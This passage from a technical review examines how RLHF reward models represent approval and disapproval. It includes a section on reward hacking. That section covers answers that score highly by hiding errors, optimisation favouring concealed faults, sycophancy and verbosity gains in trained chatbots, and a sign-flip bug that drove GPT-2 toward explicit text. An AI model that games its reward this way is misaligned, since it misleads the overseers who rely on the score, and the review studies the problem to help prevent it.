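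A small subset of the features separated the two groups cleanly, but the researchers had chosen them for that reason. The groups also differed in simpler ways. The median attempt was 1,211 words long in the high-reward group and 453 in the low-reward group, and 99% of high-reward attempts put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the attempt had closed its reasoning section would rank a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used the words in the text would do so about 83% of the time.

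Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly mark complete solutions rather than good reasoning. A ready-made SAE for the same language model, trained on ordinary text, didn't separate the groups at all.

The same problem could affect the "calculations and programming" feature in the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built. Two of the three example texts they give for it contain a boxed final answer. If the feature responds to finished solutions whether or not they are correct, it would reward a confident wrong answer. This could also explain the lack of a matching negative feature, since an unfinished solution can score lower simply by not activating the feature for finished ones.

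### Praise and criticism in the response

Approval and disapproval can also appear in the response, for example when a chatbot praises a user's plan. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, included such responses in a study of reward models built from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of two datasets, they trained 25 versions on different parts of the data, leaving each comparison out of five versions. They could then compare how well the models predicted the same preference when they had and hadn't seen it in training.

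They then tried to explain these results using 84 features of the responses, including scores for 28 emotion labels, two of which are approval and disapproval. As a group, the emotions had a modest influence on predictions for new comparisons. Their average importance was 0.14 in one dataset and 0.17 in the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models tended to predict preferences better when the two responses differed greatly in emotion.

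That pattern resembles a response to salience, but the analysis explains how well the reward models agreed with people, not what raised their scores. Comparisons between responses that differ greatly in emotion might be easy to judge, perhaps because one response is strange. The separate importance values for approval and disapproval have the same limitation. They also concern praise and criticism in the text, which a reward model could represent as a topic without using the same signals to judge the response.

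Refusals had a clearer effect. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse when the preferred response was a refusal, so the models seem to have learned that complying is usually better. Shi and colleagues found the opposite tendency in reward models that started from a version of the same language model. This fits a reward head that gives refusal a positive or negative weight depending on the training data. But the two studies used different requests, and both groups of models could have learned to refuse dangerous requests and accept harmless ones.

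### How close anyone has come to a direct test

None of these studies directly tests whether a trained reward model encodes approval and disapproval on one axis or in two separate channels. The closest measurements are in *reward-lens*, which estimated directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in Skywork and ArmoRM. The cosines between these directions were all positive, from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. The paper also proposes an SAE analysis but doesn't carry it out.

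If a reward model had only features for particular qualities, its directions for safety and correctness should have little in common. They would probably still overlap somewhat near the head, because directions that raise the score point partly along w. But in Skywork, a similar set of directions had cosines with w of only about 0.3, so two otherwise unrelated directions would have a cosine with each other of about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The four qualities therefore seem to share something besides their alignment with w, which counts against the view that the model has no general code.

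*reward-lens* made separate directions for confidence and for hedging, which ought to be near opposites, but adding either one raised Skywork's score by a similar amount. The texts used to make these directions probably differed in more than the named concept, so the directions may share goodness in general, or they may share length or polish. Because each direction comes from a contrast between two groups of texts, it can't show whether good and bad have separate channels.

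Adding and subtracting these directions produced another result that favours a signed axis, but only weakly. Skywork's score rose and fell along nearly straight lines, whereas subtracting "good" from a neutral reply should have no effect if good has its own rectified channel. However, for all six concepts tested, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's cosine with w. Adding vectors of equal length just before a linear head would produce such a constant ratio whichever arrangement the network used.

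The reward model that Zhang and colleagues built would be convenient for a better test because it already has named features with known weights. The test could count how often good and bad features are active together, but the topics of the prompts could skew the count. Suppose the calculation feature is active on 20% of responses and the crime feature on 10%. If they were unrelated, both would be active on 2%. A lower figure could mean that the features suppress each other, but it could also arise because few prompts involve both calculation and crime. A fairer count would use merits and faults that can easily occur in the same answer, such as a correct solution and an insult, and would compare responses to similar prompts.

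## Reward models built from separate or non-negative parts

Some researchers have built reward models whose parts are separate, labelled or non-negative by design. These models show that such an arrangement can work, but not that an ordinary reward model would develop it. They are better evidence about ordinary models when the new parts are added to a frozen network that was trained in the usual way, because the parts can then use only information the network already contained.

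### A reward head that can only add

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a reward model that never subtracts. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Each θ is the strength of one factor in a particular response, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for every response. Neither can be negative, so no factor can lower the score. The bias passes through a rectified unit, so it cannot be negative either.

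In an ordinary reward head, one feature can give too much credit for length while another subtracts the excess, and neither means much alone. If factors can only add to the reward, none can cancel another's excess, so training favours factors that each represent something worth adding. Topic models, which describe a document as a sum of topics, rely on the same principle.

BNRM also favours using few factors. It treats θ and Φ as uncertain quantities whose prior distribution (a Gamma distribution) is densest near zero. For each factor in a response, the network outputs a scale a and a shape c, then draws the factor's strength from a Weibull distribution:

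θ = a(−log(1 − u))^(1/c), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

With a = 0.5 and c = 2, u = 0.5 gives a strength of 0.42, and u = 0.9 gives 0.76. Because θ changes smoothly with a and c, training can adjust both even though u is drawn at random. The scale comes from a rectified unit, so many factors are exactly zero. BNRM draws the weights Φ in the same way. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty for distributions that differ from the prior.

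The table compares BNRM with ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models after training on 40,000 comparisons.

| Accuracy (%) | Gemma 2B: ordinary | Gemma 2B: BNRM | Gemma 2 2B: ordinary | Gemma 2 2B: BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from the same dataset | 68.8 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| RewardBench, after swapping 25% of training labels | 61.1 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 80.6 |

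BNRM's scores also correlated less with response length. On a test where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary model.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from non-negativity. BNRM also has sparsity and randomness, and Duan and colleagues trained it at five times the baselines' learning rate. They don't compare it with an otherwise identical model that allows negative weights.

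BNRM has no channel for disapproval, but it can still rank a bad answer last by rewarding the absence of a fault. For the four replies to the mathematics question, replacing the insult penalty with a "civility" factor equal to 3 minus the insult signal would raise every score by 3. The insult alone would then score 0 instead of −3, and the preferences would not change.

Some of BNRM's factors seem to respond to faults. Factor 343 had a strength of 0.97 on a reply that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, and GPT-5 described the factor as marking mishandled safety and low-quality replies. But its weight is 0.0302, so it raised the refusal's score by about 0.03 instead of lowering it. Training can at most shrink such a factor's weight towards zero. GPT-5's description may be wrong, though. Duan and colleagues elsewhere group the same factor with safety refusals, which are often desirable,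 and it was the strongest factor in some preferred responses as well as some rejected ones.

In 25.5% of test comparisons, the factor strengths alone favoured the wrong response, and the weights corrected the order by shrinking the misleading factors.

Duan and colleagues also put their non-negative head on Skywork, an ordinary reward model, and its RewardBench score rose from 93.1 to 93.6. They call this full fine-tuning but also report updating only the head. If only the head changed, non-negative factors can express what Skywork's activations contain at least as well as its original head did. The result still doesn't show how Skywork represents good and bad, because a single non-negative factor can carry a signed axis if the factor's zero point is low enough on that axis.

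### One model for help and another for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

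The researchers trained two networks. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learned to give more harmful answers a higher cost C, and its loss has an extra term for each answer:

−log sigmoid(s · C), where s is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one

For a harmful answer, this term is 0.13 if C is 2 and 2.13 if C is −2. The safety labels therefore set a zero point for the cost, which comparisons alone can't do. A positive cost means the answer is harmful, and a negative cost means it is safe.

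The chatbot's training maximises the average reward, J_R, while keeping J_C at or below zero. J_C is the average cost plus a constant d that sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues turn this into a single problem with a Lagrangian, a standard way of handling constraints:

minimise over the chatbot, and maximise over λ ≥ 0:  −J_R + λJ_C

The multiplier λ is the price of harm. It rises when the chatbot breaks the limit and falls when the chatbot is comfortably within it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

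new ln λ = ln λ + αλJ_C

With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a J_C of 0.5 raises λ to about 1.05 and a J_C of −0.5 lowers it to about 0.95.

An answer's effective score is its reward R minus λC. Suppose the detailed answer about serial killers has R = 3 and C = 2, and the refusal has R = 1 and C = −2. When λ is 0.25, the detailed answer scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5. When λ is 1, the refusal scores higher, 3 to 1. With two models, developers can change this trade-off without retraining either one, whereas a single-score model fixes it during training.

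The reward and cost models each have their own signed axis, one for helpfulness and one for harm, so they aren't channels for approval and disapproval. A useless, harmless answer gets a low reward and a negative cost. The sign of the cost matters because the limit applies to the average cost, which lets very safe answers make up for a harmful one. For example, one answer with a cost of 2 and two with costs of −1 average to zero. If negative costs were set to zero, the average would be 0.67 and the safe answers couldn't offset the harm.

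*BeaverTails* (2023), which used the same approach, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. One score therefore can't represent both judgments. But this approach trains two networks on different labels, so it can't show whether one network trained on a single ranking would represent help and harm separately.

Later methods mostly change how the constraint works. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of these methods. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence instead of just on average, RAD constrains the whole distribution, and SafeDPO trains the chatbot with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the chatbot generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

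### Components that have no good end

Researchers can also look for separate parts in ordinary preference data instead of choosing them beforehand. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the rejected response's final activations from the preferred one's in each comparison. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which these differences varied most, then the line at right angles to it that captured the most remaining variation, and so on. Each line can serve as a reward head, so a network with 2,048 final activations yields 2,048 heads.

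The analysis doesn't determine which end of a line is good. It uses the average of zzᵀ, the matrix of products of the entries in z, which is the same for z and −z. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every comparison would therefore give the same lines. Luo and colleagues consider both w and −w for each component, and choosing one of them makes the component a signed axis.

The lines are always at right angles, so their angles are not evidence of independent channels. As with the emotion categories, the line of greatest spread can run from bad to good even in a network with two separate channels.

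Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components of two existing reward models. The first component alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench in the Gemma model and 86.9% in the Llama model, slightly more than a single head trained on the same activations (73.3% and 86.2%). One signed line therefore seems to dominate near the output. We would expect this after preference training, which pushes preferred and rejected responses apart along the line the head uses.

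Other components captured differences that the single head missed. In the Gemma model, one component picked the preferred response in 96.4% of comparisons about humour, compared with 69.0% for the single head. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components for each quality, which inflates the results somewhat, but the best of 100 rounds of random guessing on about 80 comparisons would be only about 64% correct. So a scalar reward model's final activations can contain distinctions that are mostly lost in its score.

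### Nineteen labelled heads

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 linear heads that each predict ratings of one quality, such as correctness, safety or verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to assign the heads non-negative weights that add up to 1, which would prevent any quality from counting against a response.

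However, most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of them. Verbosity can therefore have a negative weight overall. Other faults lower the score by lowering the rating for a desirable quality. For example, an unsafe answer gets a lower safety rating.

Wang and colleagues' documentation for the model, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, gives an example whose prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". Verbosity had a weight of −0.109, and the largest weight, 0.199, was on code complexity, which has nothing to do with the request. A head is labelled for the ratings it learned from, so its label may not describe what it contributes to the score.

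Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's network from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and kept it frozen while they trained the heads and the gating network. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the original model. The heads and gating network learned from additional data, but the information they used about each response was already in the original model's activations.

In *reward-lens*, for pairs of responses that differed in verbosity, the preference formed 68% of the way through ArmoRM on average and 93% of the way through Skywork. *reward-lens* attributes such differences to ArmoRM's many objectives. But ArmoRM's network was frozen while the heads for those objectives were trained, so the difference must come from the original network or from the directions used to measure the preference.

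A 2026 audit tested whether ArmoRM's heads measure what their labels suggest. It used four analyses.

- **Correlations between heads.** Across 1,600 responses, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had rank correlations above 0.7 in size. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94.
- **Readability from the activations.** Classifiers using the final activations predicted whether each head's score was above its median with 74% to 92% accuracy. This says little about the labels, because each head is a linear function of those same activations.
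- **Angles between the heads' weights.** The weight vectors were nearly at right angles, and their angles explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores were correlated.
- **Agreement with human choices.** Only one head picked the preferred response at least 65% of the time on a mixed set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, while 17 did on RewardBench.

The third analysis is a reason for caution in any search for good and bad channels. Two directions at right angles can still give strongly correlated scores if the activations vary mostly along a line that is partly aligned with both.

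A verbosity head should measure length and detail whether or not people prefer them, so the low agreement on the mixed comparisons doesn't mean the heads failed. The audit therefore also used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one rated quality. On these pairs, the verbosity head scored the more verbose response higher 95% of the time, the complexity head scored the more complex one higher 86% of the time (on only 35 pairs), and the helpfulness head scored the more helpful one higher 67% of the time. Heads labelled safety and engagement did better than the helpfulness head on the helpfulness pairs.

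That last result is hard to interpret because the audit's labels don't all match ArmoRM's. The audit's labels include engagement, relevance, harmlessness and depth, but ArmoRM's documentation lists no heads for these. The verbosity and complexity labels seem accurate and the helpfulness label only partly so, but we can't tell from the audit what many of the other heads measure.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained their reward model's underlying network on preferences and attribute ratings together, unlike ArmoRM's. The model's preference head alone performed about as well as the average of all its heads. Training a network to rate several qualities can therefore improve it even if the final score comes from a single head.

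### Three responses that no score can rank

Some preferences can't fit any single score, however many channels produce it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

Nobody has to be inconsistent for this to happen. Three annotators could each have a clear ranking:

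| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 2/3 requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. A reward model would therefore need

r_A − r_B = 0.69  
r_B − r_C = 0.69  
r_C − r_A = 0.69

The right-hand sides add up to about 2.08, but the left-hand sides always add up to zero because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

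Separate channels for good and bad don't help. The network could compute G and D for each response and combine them in any way, with or without suppression, but each response would still end up with one number, so the three differences would add up to zero.

More detailed features can expose more of these conflicts. Dong and colleagues describe a network that doesn't distinguish A from C, so it has to give them equal scores and never has to fit the full cycle. Its predictions are still wrong, because people prefer C to A. A network that distinguishes all three doesn't have that limitation, but it does have to fit the cycle. In experiments with two sentence encoders (not reward models) and three sets of human preferences, adding dimensions reduced the error from missing distinctions but increased the error from conflicting preferences. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate number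 of dimensions.

A pairwise preference model can avoid the problem by taking both responses as input and predicting which one people prefer. It can output 2/3 for each of the three comparisons because it doesn't have to give A the same score against B as against C.

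## What each arrangement means for reward hacking

A reward model can rank ordinary responses well and still be a poor guide for training. It learns from people's comparisons of an ordinary chatbot's responses, but training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring responses, some of which score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. How the reward model combines approval and disapproval affects which mistakes lead to higher scores.

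### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before answers get worse. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and checked the gold score.

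One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per question. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

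Simple random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of every apparent gain would be real and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else is going wrong. Perhaps some changes add both merits and faults, and the proxy overvalues the merits.

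Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

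They also derived an upper bound for a simplified setting in which the true scores are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound covers any method of learning from the comparisons, so it holds whether the reward model has one axis or two channels. Separate channels could beat it only if they used new information, such as separate labels for faults.

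### One hack under four arrangements

The numbers in the next example are invented, and the conclusions follow from arithmetic, not from experiments.

Suppose an honest answer has 2 units of good and none of bad. A hacked answer is long, confident and neatly formatted but contains a serious error, so it has 6 units of good and 3 of bad. A third answer is the same hack with the error better hidden, so the reward model registers only 0.5 units of bad. People who understood the error would prefer the honest answer to both hacks.

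| Scoring rule | Honest (2, 0) | Hack (6, 3) | Hack with hidden fault (6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good minus bad | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Cap good at 3, then subtract bad | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Reject if bad exceeds 1, otherwise subtract | 2 | Rejected | 5.5 |
| Opponent channels, k = ½ | 2 | 4.5 | 5.75 |

Under plain subtraction, the hack scores higher because its merits outweigh its error. With independent channels, developers can prevent this by capping the good signal or setting a limit on the bad one. The separate cost model in Safe RLHF works like such a limit, though it applies to the average across answers. The drawback of the cap is that an honest answer with 6 units of good would score only 3, the same as one with 3.

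Opponent channels make the problem worse. The hack's strong good signal suppresses its bad signal to zero, and its lead over the honest answer grows from 1 to 2.5. A limit on the bad signal would not catch the hack, because that signal would already be zero. Developers would have to measure both signals before the channels suppress each other.

On a signed axis, the hack is at 3 and the honest answer is at 2. Any rule that gives higher values higher scores will rank the hack higher, and a cap can at best produce a tie. To tell an answer that mixes merits and faults from a modest answer with no faults, developers would need information from before the network combined the merits and faults, as with the two equal-scoring responses considered earlier.

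If the network has no general code, the 6 units of good might be 4 for confidence and 2 for formatting. The 3 units of bad might come from a feature for calculation errors. A limit on that feature would reject this hack but not one that relied on flattery. Limiting the sum of the negative terms would also be unreliable, because the same hack might produce no negative terms if the network rewarded accuracy instead of penalising errors.

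### Faults that the reward model misses

The hack with the hidden fault passes both the cap and the limit. Separate channels therefore help against compensation, but not against faults that the reward model fails to detect.

Optimisation also makes undetected faults more likely. Once the good signal reaches its cap, an answer can score higher only by lowering the bad signal, and hiding a fault lowers it as effectively as fixing the fault. If 1% of hacked answers hid their faults well enough to pass, a search through 1,000 hacked answers would find about ten of these.

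A separate channel can't learn about faults that are missing from its training labels either. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2 to summarise news articles using about 60,000 human comparisons. The researchers asked labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labelers preferred the copied summaries, but the researchers thought the human ones captured the overall message better.

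OpenAI suspects that labelers saved time by choosing summaries that copied from the source text. A "bad" channel trained on the same choices would not have learned to penalize copying, and might even have learned to penalize original wording.

### One axis and a flipped sign

A signed axis is easy to monitor because researchers need to find only one direction and can follow the chatbot's answers along it during training. But a monitor that uses the same axis as the reward can't distinguish a better answer from a successful hack, because both move in the same direction.

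A single score also leaves training vulnerable to a reversed sign. In the same GPT-2 project, a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI notes that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which controls drift from the original language model, so the model wrote fluent text with negative sentiment. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers noticed only after training had finished.

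This accident doesn't show that the reward model had a signed axis. The bug was in the training code, and flipping the score of a two-channel model would also turn good − bad into bad − good. A separate limit on bad would have rejected the explicit text, but only if the bug had left the limit's sign unchanged.

Flipping only a rectified good signal would do less damage. Its lowest value is zero, so training would favour answers with no merits, such as empty ones, instead of the most harmful ones. The non-negative reward model described earlier wouldn't necessarily have this protection, because its score can be higher when an answer contains no insults, and flipping that score would reward insults.

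Scoring a few obviously good and bad answers before training would catch a reward model whose sign was wrong, whatever its internal arrangement. To catch a sign error introduced later in the code, the check would have to use the final reward the chatbot receives. OpenAI also suggested letting any labeler stop a training run that was going wrong.

### Does formatting add approval or hide faults?

Experiments on removing biases could show how hacks raise the score. Neat formatting, for example, might add approval directly, or it might make the reward model less sensitive to errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 3, and a wrong one scores 1 because it has 3 units of good and 2 of bad. The table shows the correct answer's lead if formatting adds 2 units of good to any answer, or if it hides 2 units of bad.

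| Which answer has formatting | Lead if formatting adds good | Lead if formatting hides bad |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answer only | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong answer only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

If researchers made the reward model ignore formatting, every lead would return to 2. When only the wrong answer has formatting, the lead would rise from 0 to 2 whether formatting adds good or hides bad, so researchers couldn't use this improvement to distinguish the two. If formatting adds good, accuracy should also fall when only the correct answer has formatting. If formatting hides bad, accuracy should instead improve when both answers have it.

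In *SteerRM*, researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and then remove the formatting to make plain versions. They found the ten SAE features that formatting activated most strongly and consistently, then set them to zero in six Llama-based reward models.

The result was tested on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and by 1.0 point when the styles matched.

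We would expect this pattern if formatting adds approval. Wrong answers in the easy pairs never have Markdown, so if formatting only hid faults, ignoring it should not have changed accuracy on those pairs. *SteerRM* also attributes the drop in accuracy to losing a shortcut that had helped on easy pairs.

The results can't show whether formatting adds approval or removes a fixed penalty for plain text, because either would change every answer's score by the same amount. The researchers also kept only features that were more active on formatted text, so they couldn't have found a disapproval feature that formatting switches off. Such features may exist, because even after the edit, accuracy was about 20 points lower on hard pairs than on pairs with matching styles, compared with 28 points before, though some of that gap comes from length.

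In another experiment, the researchers added polite phrases to the rejected responses, which lowered one Skywork reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Because they added the phrases only to the worse responses, politeness could have either increased approval or reduced disapproval of the responses' faults.

### Removing a direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler repair on five reward models. For each bias, they took the difference between the mean final activations for two sets of answers, such as verbose and concise ones, and removed that direction from the activations before the reward head.

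The effect of length differed between models. On school math problems, an older reward model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer to a wrong one only 49.5% of the time, but 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was verbose. Removing the length direction lowered its accuracy on verbose correct answers to 46.6%. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI had the opposite bias. Its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer was verbose, and removing the length direction raised it to 75.5%.

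Hidden faults probably don't explain the older model's preference for length, because the researchers lengthened only correct answers, which should have had few faults to hide. The newer model's bias might have come from an added penalty for length or a weaker response to correctness.

To test the effect of expressed uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When the correct answer contained this phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the repair, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across the five models. Hedging also lowered the scores of wrong answers. On one set of mathematics questions, a Skywork model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it only 0.7% of the time. Wrong answers get no credit for correctness, so hedging must do more than weaken approval of correct answers. It could add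 disapproval or remove approval of a confident tone.

Some reward models also favoured answers in a particular position in a list. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the DeBERTa model, but stayed at about 7.6 in one Skywork model. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

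Removing a direction p of length 1 just before a linear head is equivalent to changing the head's weights w:

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

This kind of repair therefore can't show whether a bias added approval or removed disapproval. For example, if p has a weight of 2 in the head, a confident tone might raise the score by 2 by moving an answer along p from 0 to 1, which adds approval, or from −1 to 0, which removes disapproval. Removing p cancels the rise in both cases.

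The resulting scores can also be misleading, because adding the same amount to all of them changes how far each average appears to have moved without affecting any preference. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction lowered the average score of preferred responses from 18.06 to 3.34, while the average for rejected ones barely changed, from −2.16 to −1.89. The repair therefore appears to have removed only approval, but adding about 7.2 to every score afterward would turn these changes into a fall of 7.5 and a rise of 7.5.

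The method worked poorly for sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues studied as agreement with an answer the user suggests. In the Allen Institute model, removing the agreement direction lowered agreement with wrong suggestions on general-knowledge questions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But it also lowered agreement with correct suggestions, from 82.6% to 37.2%, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. On mathematics questions, it raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

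Agreement is a merit only when the user is right, so a fixed weight on an agreement feature will be wrong in some cases, as would a fixed weight on caution. The researchers also found small preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, and they expect a single direction to capture these poorly.

### A different repair for each dataset

If a reward model has no general code, each superficial feature affects the score separately, so correcting for one leaves the others in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found something similar in chatbots trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, where correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

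In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found directions in a reward model's final activations for qualities such as length, confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and decided how much to reduce the head's weight along each one. For each new dataset, the method picks the edits that seem to matter most, using the responses and their scores but no preference labels.

Combining several edits raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models. The best edits differed between models and datasets. On one test, using the same edit for every dataset raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 6.0 for a single edit chosen for that dataset.

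Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with one of the reward models before and after editing it, which let them measure some hacking directly. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot, judged by Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Trained with original reward model | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
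| Trained with edited reward model | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |

The original reward model made answers 57 words longer with almost no gain in quality, and the edit prevented most of this. The need for different repairs fits a model with no general code, but it doesn't rule out a signed axis, because length and flattery could be separate features that move an answer along the same approval axis and still need separate corrections. Like the repairs by Fein and colleagues, these edits change only the head, so they can't show whether a bias added approval or removed disapproval.

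### Changing the training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to prevent biases by weighting some training comparisons more than others. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. Across these versions, they measured how the loss on each training comparison varied with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. This gives the comparison's susceptibility, an estimate of how each benchmark loss would change if the comparison had more weight. If the two losses tend to fall together, more weight on the comparison should lower the benchmark loss.

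The researchers chose weights that should improve accuracy on hard pairs and reduce it on easy ones, then retrained the model. The weight was negative for 5.3% of comparisons, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on hard pairs, but fell by 14.0 points on easy pairs and 1.5 points on pairs with matching styles.

The fall in accuracy on easy pairs isn't evidence that style adds approval, because the researchers deliberately aimed for it. The result for pairs with matching styles is more informative, because removing the influence of elaborate style should have improved accuracy there if that style had been hiding faults. Accuracy didn't improve, though retraining could have caused other changes that offset a gain.

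The new weights also made the model worse at judging requests that sound dangerous but are safe to answer. On easy pairs of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. These comparisons taught the model not to refuse needlessly, but they also favoured long responses, so their average weight had dropped to 0.27. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1.

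The researchers then set separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety request. This nearly eliminated the damage on safe requests, where accuracy on easy pairs fell by 1.7 points. But the gain on hard pairs was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version.
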